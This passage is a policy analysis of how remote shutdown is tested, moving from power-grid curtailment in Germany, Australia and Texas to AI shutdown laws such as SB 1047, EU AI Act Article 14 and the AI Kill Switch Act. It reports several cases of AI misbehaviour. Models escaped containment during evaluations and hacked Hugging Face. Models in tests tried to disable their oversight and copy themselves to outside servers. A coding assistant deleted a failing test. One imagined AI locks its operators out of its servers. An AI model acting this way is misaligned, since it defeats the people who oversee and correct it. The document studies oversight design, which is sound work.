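| Plant size | Solar | Wind | Biomass | Other | Storage | Conventional | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
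| 100 kW to 1 MW | 60 | 73 | 50 | 45 | 20 | 35 | 57 |
| 1 to 10 MW | 82 | 86 | 47 | 54 | 27 | 37 | 82 |
| Over 10 MW | 79 | 100 | 30 | 48 | 77 | 81 | 78 |
| All sizes | 73 | 86 | 47 | 50 | 74 | 77 | |

About a quarter of the plants that must by law be remotely controllable were not. TransnetBW doesn't specify whether the table's percentages count plants or megawatts. The grid's stability depends on megawatts, and the two measures can differ widely. If nine 1-megawatt plants respond and one 91-megawatt plant doesn't, 90 percent of the plants have responded but only 9 percent of the megawatts.

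The result also can't show who is at fault. A plant may fail the test because its owner never installed a receiver, or because the grid operator has no way to send the signal. TransnetBW wants the authorities to apply the law's penalties consistently. That might get owners to install missing receivers, but it wouldn't give a grid operator the means to send the signal.

That link is often missing for smaller plants. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), reported that plants below 25 kilowatts generally didn't have to be controllable, and that many grid operators had no way to curtail controllable plants between 25 and 100 kilowatts. It cited estimates that only about half of Germany's solar plants were controllable. The first test therefore probably gives too favourable a picture of the whole solar fleet. The 2026 test was due to include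 many smaller plants.

### South Australia's emergency backstop

Australia has tested its controls in real emergencies. Its "emergency backstop" reduces generation from rooftop solar and other small sources when operators have no less disruptive options left. Since September 2020, South Australia has required new solar systems to have a "relevant agent", a company that can curtail the system remotely when the local network company, SA Power Networks, tells it to.

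On 14 March 2021, less than six months later, operators used the scheme to keep the state's grid secure. According to AEMO, they cut about 71 megawatts by three methods:

- 17 megawatts came from larger solar plants with industrial control links.
- 14 megawatts came from systems that relevant agents curtailed.
- 40 megawatts came from raising the voltage on the local network.

The new remote disconnection scheme therefore supplied only a fifth of the cut. Raising the voltage works because inverters reduce their output or switch off when the voltage gets too high. This method needs no internet connection and also affects systems installed before the 2020 rule. AEMO recommends using it only rarely, because frequent use can harm customers' equipment.

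Relevant agents also performed poorly in later events. During several days of emergency operation in November 2022, about 30 to 40 percent of their systems responded correctly, and some of those may have been reacting to a voltage increase. In August 2024, SA Power Networks tested the whole fleet in a "fire drill", and about 49 percent of systems responded. Some agents achieved 80 to 90 percent, and others 10 to 30 percent.

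Installers hadn't been required to check that a new system could receive commands, so nobody knew how many could. Some agents' computer platforms couldn't handle thousands of commands at once. Agents also sent each command only once, so a system that was offline at that moment never received it.

#### One event with three response rates

In July 2023 SA Power Networks began replacing relevant agents with a scheme called flexible exports. The installer tests the connection on site, and the system then communicates with the network company every hour. Customers who join can normally export up to 10 kilowatts per phase, while those who don't join have a fixed limit of 1.5 kilowatts. About 85 to 90 percent of eligible customers have joined.

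The company used the scheme in an emergency on 15 February 2024, when eligible systems were generating about 11.1 megawatts. AEMO used meter data to work out what happened to that output:

| Outcome | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Cut by systems that responded to the command | 4.1 |
| Cut by systems that lost contact and reverted to a low export limit | 0.8 |
| Still generated, but used on the customer's own property, as the scheme allows | 2.2 |
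| Still exported by systems that hadn't passed the installation test | 2.0 |
| Still exported by systems that had passed the test but didn't respond | 0.8 |
| Exported by systems that exceeded their fixed limit | 1.0 |
| Exported by systems that kept to their fixed limit | 0.1 |

The scheme cut 4.9 megawatts, or 44 percent of the generation. Leaving out the power that customers were entitled to use themselves raises the figure to about 55 percent. Counting only systems that had passed the installation test raises it to 86 percent. All three figures are correct, and a company reporting its own performance could choose the highest.

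AEMO suggests that all regions use the same measure, which would divide the megawatts avoided within 60 minutes by the generation of all systems legally required to have a backstop. The megawatts avoided would include those avoided through fixed limits and lost-contact settings. The denominator would include systems that were installed incorrectly or never registered, which a measure based on certified equipment would miss.

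### Tests and compliance in other Australian states

In Western Australia, the electricity retailer Synergy tests its whole fleet twice a year, before the seasons of low demand. The exercise includes the grid operator and the network company, so staff also practise passing on the order. Synergy then compares its platform's report with meter data. About 75 percent of correctly connected systems typically respond. If a manufacturer's systems perform badly, Synergy excludes all of them from its expected emergency capacity until the manufacturer fixes the problem.

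Across Australia, AEMO found that about 70 to 80 percent of systems were correctly set up two to three years after a scheme began. When internet-based schemes were used at full scale, 70 to 85 percent of the correctly set up systems responded. Multiplying the two ranges implies that roughly 50 to 68 percent of all systems would respond, well below the 76 percent in the earlier example.

Queensland sends an audio-frequency signal along the power lines, rather than over the internet, to a device beside the inverter. This should make commands fast and dependable, but it doesn't prevent poor installation. By May 2025, about 71 percent of sites that needed the device had one. On first inspection, only 26 percent of those were compliant, and the failures appeared to be linked to incorrectly configured inverters. The compliance rate among audited sites rose to 59 percent after the network companies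 notified installers.

South Australia improved compliance through a "traffic light" scheme, which requires installers to show that a rising share of their systems works correctly in order to keep installing. Compliance with fixed export limits rose from 40 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in June 2025 after SA Power Networks added those limits to the scheme.

Slow responses are harder to fix. AEMO wants a response within about 60 minutes, but in past events systems from four manufacturers took one to three hours, and some devices took up to six. An inverter that stops within five seconds of receiving a command would pass the European test even if the manufacturer's server had delayed the command for three hours.

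When AEMO reported in mid-2025, no Australian regulation required manufacturers to keep those servers reliable. One network company in Victoria drafted a service agreement for manufacturers but found it had no legal way to impose it. Governments had also not formally decided who should monitor and enforce correct installation. AEMO could verify South Australia's results from meter data but lacked access to the household data needed to do the same in Western Australia.

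Some systems also fail to restart promptly. About 28,000 systems switched off successfully in South Australia's August 2024 drill, and more than 99.7 percent were exporting again within a week. Twenty-six took more than a month, and six of those still hadn't recovered by May 2025. The owners of those 26 systems lost income because of the drill.

New South Wales is introducing its own backstop. According to the NSW Government's *Emergency Backstop Mechanism*, network companies may reduce exports or pause generation only when AEMO instructs them to. *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism*, a notice from the network company Ausgrid, requires all new and upgraded solar systems to be ready for backstop commands from 22 February 2027. Systems approved before 23 November 2026 can remain exempt if they are operating by 22 May 2027. Because the rule covers only new and upgraded systems, many older panels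 would remain beyond the operator's control even with full compliance.

### Disconnecting large loads in Texas

Texas has applied a similar idea to electricity demand. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, responds to the rapid growth of data centres and other very large electricity users. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, these users must accept curtailment during firm load shedding unless they count as critical. The law also creates a voluntary programme in which users of 75 megawatts or more can reduce demand or switch to backup generators when utilities ask.

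The mandatory part requires utilities to write curtailment protocols and install any equipment needed to carry them out, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. It covers only connections made after 31 December 2025 and exempts critical industrial and natural gas facilities. Whether an outsider could test compliance depends on what the protocols require. A requirement that a data centre cut its demand to 10 megawatts within 15 minutes of an order would be easy to check at the meter, unlike a requirement for a "coordinated response".

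A 75-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 15,000 rooftop systems generate at 5 kilowatts each. Utilities therefore have far fewer devices to reach than in Australia, and they can open a breaker if the customer doesn't respond. But each failure matters much more, because if one of 10 such data centres doesn't shut off, the utility loses a tenth of the planned cut.

Some data centres share a site with a power station and draw much of their electricity directly from it. The Public Utility Commission of Texas decided its first case on such an arrangement under the law on 24 July 2026. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that in an emergency the data centre may have to cut its electricity use by more than the power station's capacity. For example, a 300-megawatt data centre paired with a 200-megawatt power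 station could have to cut more than 200 megawatts.

Texas regulators have also approved rules requiring large loads to stay connected during brief grid disturbances. Data centres often switch to backup power when the voltage dips, and if many switch at once, the sudden drop in demand can destabilise the grid. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load in northern Virginia disconnected itself after a power line fault. Large power users dispute whether the Texas grid operator has the authority to set such rules, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

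Power grid rules are meant to keep the grid stable, so they can require the same data centre to stay connected at one moment and disconnect at another. They don't regulate what the data centre's computers do. A data centre with enough backup generation can comply fully with a curtailment order by cutting its grid demand to zero, while its computers and any AI models on them keep running.

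## What AI laws and bills mean by shutting down a model

A curtailment order can leave AI models running on backup power, so lawmakers who want to stop the models have to specify something else to switch off, such as a training run, the model's outputs, its users' access or the computers that run it. AI laws and bills differ in what they require to be switched off, and most set no time limit for doing it.

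### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later, gave an unusually specific definition of shutdown. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, including exact copies and modified versions. The definition included only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The bill mainly covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million.

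An inspector could have built a reasonable test from this definition. The developer would list every training run and every running copy, someone would order the shutdown, and the inspector would look for anything still running. But two inspectors could disagree about whether a shutdown that took an hour was prompt. The test could also have missed a copy that wasn't on the list, such as one that a researcher had started on a spare server and forgotten.

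An earlier draft of the bill worried developers who publish their model weights, because they can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Limiting the duty to what the developer controls solved that problem, but it meant that a "full" shutdown could leave thousands of copies running. The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, so the developer would not always have been the only one able to stop a model.

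Under the bill, developers would have described in their own safety protocols when they would carry out a full shutdown, so they would largely have chosen the trigger themselves. The bill had no rule on restarting. It would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, much as machinery standards require that a stop not create further hazards.

In the veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's scope rather than its definition of a shutdown. He said the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

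### State laws that require reports but no stop

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, contains no shutdown requirement. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If a developer promises a shutdown procedure in its framework, it must keep that promise.

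New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, but it doesn't require a shutdown capability either. Under either law, a developer could report on time that it had lost control of a model without having any way to stop it.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill after a series of incidents with rogue AI (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He did not require a shutoff yet but asked experts to consider one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Five days later the state named four advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. Goldman described one of the questions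 as "whether a model can be reliably shut down" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026), which no one can answer until California has a definition of "shut down".

### Europe's "stop" button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to the language of machinery standards. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to intervene in a system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

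The Act doesn't define a safe state, and the right one depends on the system. Software that ranks job applicants is probably safe once it stops producing rankings, although the button won't undo rejections the employer has already sent. Stopping software that helps run a water supply may be more dangerous than leaving it running, unless a person or a simpler controller takes over the pumps. A tester can press the button and see whether the software stops, but has to understand the surrounding operation to judge whether the result is safe.

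The article sets no stopping time and no rule on restarting. It also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that its system needs a different kind of intervention.

The stop button affects only the system used by the deployer, the organisation that assigns people to oversee that system and controls the button. If an employer's ranking software relies on a model that an AI company runs for thousands of customers, pressing the button stops the ranking software, but the model keeps serving the other customers.

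The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is used in certain areas, such as hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product. A frontier model isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful. The separate rules on general-purpose models don't require a stop button, but the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall is the nearest European equivalent to a shutdown order for a frontier model, because the Act's definition of recalling an AI system includes disabling its use. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

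Article 14 isn't in force yet for these systems. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The delay was partly because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for the Act's harmonised standards. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Without a finished standard, providers have to decide for themselves what a safe halt means and defend that decision.

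#### Controllability in ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, is an international technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. It treats controllability as a property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in an AI system's functioning. Machinery standards require a human action to start an emergency stop, so an AI system that only another program could halt might count as controllable without having an emergency stop in the machinery sense.

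The specification covers how a controller observes a system's state, how the system changes state, and how control passes between the system and a person, including the resources the handover requires and what could go wrong during it. It also covers verification and validation.

Describing a system by its states and the transitions between them could make compliance with Article 14 easier to test. A provider would define "running" and "halted" states, list what an observer should see in each, and specify how the system moves from one to the other. For the water supply software, "halted" might mean that it has sent no commands for ten seconds and that an operator has confirmed control of the pumps. The specification is a framework for all kinds of automated AI systems, so a provider or a more specific standard would still have to set figures such as the ten seconds.

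### Four actions in the AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to frontier models directly. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives numbered it H.R. 9917. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to write rules requiring companies to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

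- stop inference of the covered technology
- terminate users' access to it
- suspend access for accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
- "shut down such technology"

The bill doesn't define shutting down a model. Courts usually assume that each item in a list adds something to the others, so shutting down should mean more than ending inference and access. It might mean cutting power to the servers, ending any training, or disconnecting the tools through which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) acts on other computers. It can't mean deleting the model, because a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the weights, which leaves the stopped model ready to run again.

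Training is the hardest case. SB 1047 listed it, but the House bill doesn't mention it. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and scoring the results, which requires running the models. Suppose a company stops serving customers but leaves such a training run going. One tester might fail the company for not stopping inference, because the model is still producing outputs, while another might consider the run training and pass the company, because the bill doesn't list training.

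Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue the binding rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down. Companies could therefore be legally required to be able to shut down a model about three months before the government publishes its advice on how to do it. Unlike harmonised standards in Europe, the voluntary standards wouldn't give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity.

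When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated approach, in which the response depends on how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow the model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move users to an earlier version. This would help customers who depend on the model. For example, a hospital could keep an older version running if the fault affected only the new one.

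#### Which companies and models it covers

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million "at the prevailing market price of cloud computing", but it doesn't specify the date of that price. A training run that used 50 million hours of chip time would cost $125 million at $2.50 an hour and $95 million at $1.90, so a model could stop being covered when prices fell, without becoming any safer. SB 1047 avoided this problem by using prices at the start of training.

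A company must also make the technology available to others through an online service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" in the bill means a particular model, a model released in January would be exempt for the rest of that year because it had no revenue the year before. If it means all of the company's covered technology, the largest developers would be covered immediately. The Secretary could settle this in the annual updates the bill requires to its definitions of covered companies and technology.

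The definition applies to the company that operates the model, but that company may not control every way of stopping it. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes many levels of intervention, from disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre to blocking network addresses. Each level has its own "intervention owner", who may not be the developer. If a rogue agent had moved to rented servers, it might keep running there even after the developer cut off its own service. The cloud company could stop the agent, but the House bill would direct the emergency order to the "covered entity at issue".

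#### What would trigger an order

Under the House bill, a shutdown order would follow a decision by the Secretary, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. That makes the order an override rather than an emergency stop. The company would need a way to tell real orders from forged ones, as with overrides in telecommunications, but the bill doesn't provide it.

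Covered incidents fall into four groups. One is conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Investigators could count the deaths and losses, but they might dispute for months whether the model caused them. Another is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down. Investigators might find evidence of this in server logs.

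The other two kinds of incident are much harder to judge. One occurs when a model conceals a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, but researchers have no agreed way to establish what a model intends. The other is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This has no minimum level of harm. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so even this minor event could be grounds for an emergency order, although the order would still have to be proportionate.

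All four kinds of incident have to occur before the Secretary can act. Supporters sometimes describe the power more broadly. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe in a press release from Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). But in the bill, a credible risk matters only for the graduated measures that companies may have to prepare.

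#### How quickly the model would have to stop

The only time limit on carrying out an order is "as soon as practicable". It applies to preserving the weights and activity records, notifying users, and confirming that the company has carried out the order, but not directly to the stop itself. A company can't confirm a stop that hasn't happened, so the phrase implies a prompt stop, but it doesn't give testers a specific time limit to test against.

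Much of the delay could come before the order. A company would have up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and a service answering 1,000 requests a second would answer about 1.3 billion in that time. Until an order arrived, the bill would require the company to be able to stop the model but not to stop it, though a responsible company would presumably act sooner.

Disobeying an emergency order carries a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations carry up to $2 million a day. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in more than $20 million a day, so ignoring an order for a day could cost it less than complying. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

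A violation caused by a technical defect also doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose shutdown command failed in an emergency but was fixed four weeks later.

#### Who may restart it

The bill doesn't specify what must be true before a model can run again, or who decides. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a request that gets no answer in that time counts as refused. The company can also take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

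These provisions let a company challenge the order but don't specify how it can show that it has fixed the model. A rule comparable to a machine's reset and separate start might require the company to identify the cause, show that the fault no longer occurs, and get written permission to resume.

| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer, under conditions it writes itself | A person assigned to oversee the system | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a covered incident |
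| End state | Training and operation have ceased | A halt in a safe state, undefined | Any of several actions, with "shut down" undefined |
| Time | "Promptly" | No limit | "As soon as practicable" |
| Reach | Training, models and derivatives the developer controls | One high-risk system | One company's covered technology |
| Restart | No rule | No rule | No rule beyond appeals |
| Would two testers agree? | Largely, except on time | On whether the system halts, less so on whether it is safe | On ending users' access, but not on "shut down" |

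### Would the Hugging Face incident have counted?

Days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In the Americans for Responsible Innovation statement *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie reports that the models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The tests involved a model OpenAI had not yet released.

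The bill might not have applied to this incident, although Lieu's office presents it as a response. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is useful because, without it, a laboratory that got a model to resist shutdown during a test would have caused a covered incident.

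OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing, since the models were running in an evaluation when they escaped. The government could answer that the testing ended at the boundary of the test environment and the attack on Hugging Face took place outside it. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government's answer because it requires a "controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to a controlled environment.

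A company is covered only if it makes the technology available to others and earns enough money from it. An unreleased model meets neither condition by itself, so the company's coverage would again depend on whether "such technology" means one model or all of the company's covered technology.

SB 53 has a narrower exclusion. Its critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Such deception during a test of something else could therefore still be reportable. Congress could go further and end the exemption whenever a model affects a computer outside the test environment without permission. Investigators could often check that from network records without deciding what the model intended.

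The gap matters because Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures within weeks, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). Developers test their most capable models before release, so an exemption for testing could apply when they know least about how a model behaves.

Lieu's office also cites the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. The government acted because of the models' hacking capabilities, but a dangerous capability counts as a covered incident only if one of the listed events occurs.

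### Other proposals: who holds the switch and what it stops

The AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but make the developer responsible for activating it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The government could check whether a switch existed but could not press it. That avoids the problem of defining when officials may intervene, but it relies on a company to stop its own product when doing so might cost it millions of dollars and reveal a serious mistake.

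A proposed amendment in the UK Parliament concerns shutting down data centres, rather than models, and holding emergency exercises. A data centre is easy to identify, and an observer can see whether it has shut down. But its computers may also run banking, health and government services unrelated to the emergency, and the same model may be running in other buildings or abroad. The exercises could reveal these problems in advance, as South Australia's "fire drill" did for its solar panels, if participants measured what stopped.

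An early version of Montana's Right to Compute Act would have required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. That end state is fairly clear, and an inspector could test it at a power station by switching off the AI and checking whether the staff could run the plant. The version enacted in 2025 instead requires operators to develop a risk management policy that considers recognised standards. An inspector can check whether the policy exists, but a plant could have one and still be unable to operate without its AI.

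### The case for a shutdown law

Ted Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport, and that such systems can resist human intervention. His office points out that developers of the most powerful models currently have no duty to maintain a working way to intervene. Companies that run a model on their own computers can presumably switch those computers off, but a legal duty would make them prepare for the harder cases, in which a model has access to other systems or thousands of customers depend on it.

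Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. These results show that a stop is unsafe if it depends on the model's cooperation, which is a reason to put the mechanism outside the model. Because the tests were designed to provoke such behaviour, they don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

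Another argument is commercial. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects customers to prefer agents that their developers can shut down. If he is right, companies have their own reasons to build good controls. They would still have little incentive to pay for protecting people who aren't their customers from harm, but a law could provide one.

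Some people support legislation because they are concerned about government power. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States already has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The House bill would at least require a stated incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court. Someone who distrusts the government might prefer those limits to improvised shutdowns under laws written for other purposes.

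Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. However, respondents may have imagined something simpler than any of these bills, and their support for an off switch doesn't show who they think should control it or which services they think it should interrupt.

### Objections to a shutdown law

Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September 2026 to pass the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, arguing that an open-ended mandate could affect AI throughout the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. The next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry after one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox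 News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

The prescription example is a stronger objection to a short requirement for "advanced" AI than to the House bill. Few makers of medical software earn $500 million from a model that cost over $100 million to train. But many of them could rent such a model from a large AI company, and their products might stop working if the government shut it down. The House bill would have the Secretary consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but it doesn't require a backup for every hospital or pharmacy.

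Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected this because another study could cause further delay. They disagree partly about which mistake would be worse. A badly drafted law could disrupt useful services for years, while a delay matters most if a serious loss of control happens before Congress acts.

An opinion article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity publication, raises a different concern, arguing that mandatory controls could introduce new weaknesses into digital infrastructure. It compares the House bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in the 1990s that would have let officials with a warrant decode private communications. The article instead favors mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules.

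The comparison is only partly apt, because the government would have had access to the Clipper Chip's keys, while under the House bill it would send an order to a company that keeps control of its own systems. An attacker who learned to imitate such an order, or broke into the company's shutdown tool, could still cause a widespread outage. The risk would be greater if Homeland Security required a direct electronic connection, which the bill neither requires nor forbids.

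*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues against the bill by imagining an attack in which an AI disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The scenario also shows why a company might need a way to cut power or network connections that doesn't depend on passwords the model could change.

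Another objection is that stopping one company's model may achieve little. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which argues against the June withdrawal, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts and an OpenAI model in two. Ten attempts are too few to show that either model was better, which supports the view that the capability was no longer unique. The article also points to Chinese models with openly available weights. This is a strong argument against using a shutdown to keep a capability from spreading, but a weaker one when a particular system is out of control, because stopping that system ends the immediate harm even if other systems could cause the same harm.

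The German broadcaster DW observes that a shutdown law would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Officials wouldn't know which servers ran a company's model or which customers depended on it. Letting officials stop the model directly would reduce that reliance, but would bring back the security risk that critics associate with the Clipper Chip.

The power could also extend beyond rogue models to user accounts. The House bill would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's terms. An emergency order could require such a suspension only after a covered incident and in proportion to it. But a loss of control would qualify however little harm it caused, so a covered incident might occur soon.

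### Can rulemaking supply the missing details?

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticises the proposals for leaving "dangerously unclear" who would decide on a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. Defenders of such bills can reply that Congress shouldn't write engineering specifications into law because technology changes faster than statutes, and that an agency can consult experts and revise its rules every year, as the House bill requires.

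European machinery law supports that reply because it leaves exact limits to the standards beneath it. Homeland Security could set similar limits for AI by defining "shut down", requiring a company to stop inference within five minutes of an internal command, and specifying which training runs count. Nothing in the bill seems to prevent this.

Rules could resolve less of the uncertainty about triggers. The bill instructs the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology, but not the definition of a covered incident. The department could publish its view of when structured testing ends, but a company could challenge that view in court. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Congress would therefore have to settle whether an incident like the one at Hugging Face allows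 a shutdown order, along with the 15-day limit for reporting and the 30-day limit for correcting defects.

The 90-day deadline is also a problem because federal agencies normally publish a draft rule, collect comments and respond to them, which often takes a year or more. Even the FCC's radar detection rule, which had exact numbers, took three more years to become testable. Homeland Security could meet the deadline by copying the bill's four actions into a rule, but companies would then be bound by a rule no clearer than the bill.

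Congress was in no hurry to settle these questions. Shortly before Kennedy's attempt in the Senate, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that the chance of action before the November elections was almost gone. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence or Josh Hawley's AI safety bill. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act. In November 2026, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed the House bill among the proposals, along with a separate kill switch bill from Representative Tom Kean. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

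## Who would verify that an AI model can be shut down

If Congress defines what it means to shut down a model, somebody will still have to check that companies can do it. A company might claim that it has a shutdown capability, that the capability works, or that it carried out a particular order, and each claim needs different evidence. To show that it has the capability, the company could produce the software tool, the written procedure and the names of the staff authorized to use the tool. To show that the tool works, the company would have to use it on running systems and measure what stopped and how fast. To show that it obeyed an order, the company would need records from that day, preferably including some kept by outsiders.

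One of these claims can be true while another is false. The chlorine plant in Festus had shutdown buttons, and its workers pressed them, but the valves did not close fully. An inspector who checked only that the buttons existed and had been pressed could have passed the plant.

### Checks under the AI Kill Switch Act

Verification under the AI Kill Switch Act would mainly establish whether a company had carried out an order. The company would have to confirm this to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would then have to verify it. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives allows verification by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry is data that a system records automatically about its own operation, such as which servers ran a model and when. The company would have to preserve these records for the Secretary's staff to examine.

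An auditor who reads the company's server logs learns only about the servers that appear in them, while an inspector on site can look for others. The bill leaves the choice of method to the Secretary and sets no deadline for the check. The duty to verify begins only when the company confirms that it has obeyed. If a company never sent a confirmation, the Secretary would have to use separate powers to investigate and to demand documents and testimony.

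The bill does not require companies to test their shutdown capability before an incident. Companies would have to "maintain" the capability, and the Secretary might argue that maintaining it requires testing it. A company could reply that Congress asked only for the capability and for incident reports. The Secretary could also recommend drills in the voluntary standards, or demand the results of any drills that companies had already run.

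The 30-day allowance for correcting technical defects would help a company that runs drills, because it could repair a fault it found without paying a penalty. But the 30 days start when someone discovers the defect. A company that never ran a drill could have a broken shutdown tool for years before the 30 days began, so the clause gives it little reason to look for defects.

The public might not learn the result of a check either. Under the bill, freedom of information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit. The Secretary would have to tell Congress which company received an order, why, and what the order required, but not whether the model had stopped. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a shutdown tool could help an attacker. Publishing stopping times and pass rates would reveal much less, and the FCC already lets anyone read the test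 reports for most wireless routers.

### Outside audits in California and Europe

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required more checking before an incident. From 2026, developers of covered models would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to assess whether they complied with the bill's safety duties, including the ability to carry out a full shutdown. They would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and give the Attorney General an unredacted copy on request. A senior officer would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

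The bill required auditors to follow best practices and any state regulations on auditing, but not to watch a shutdown. An auditor might have asked the developer to stop a running model, or might have accepted a written procedure and interviews with staff instead.

SB 53, which California did enact, requires no comparable audit. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures meant to reduce them, but the developers can choose whether those third parties test a shutdown.

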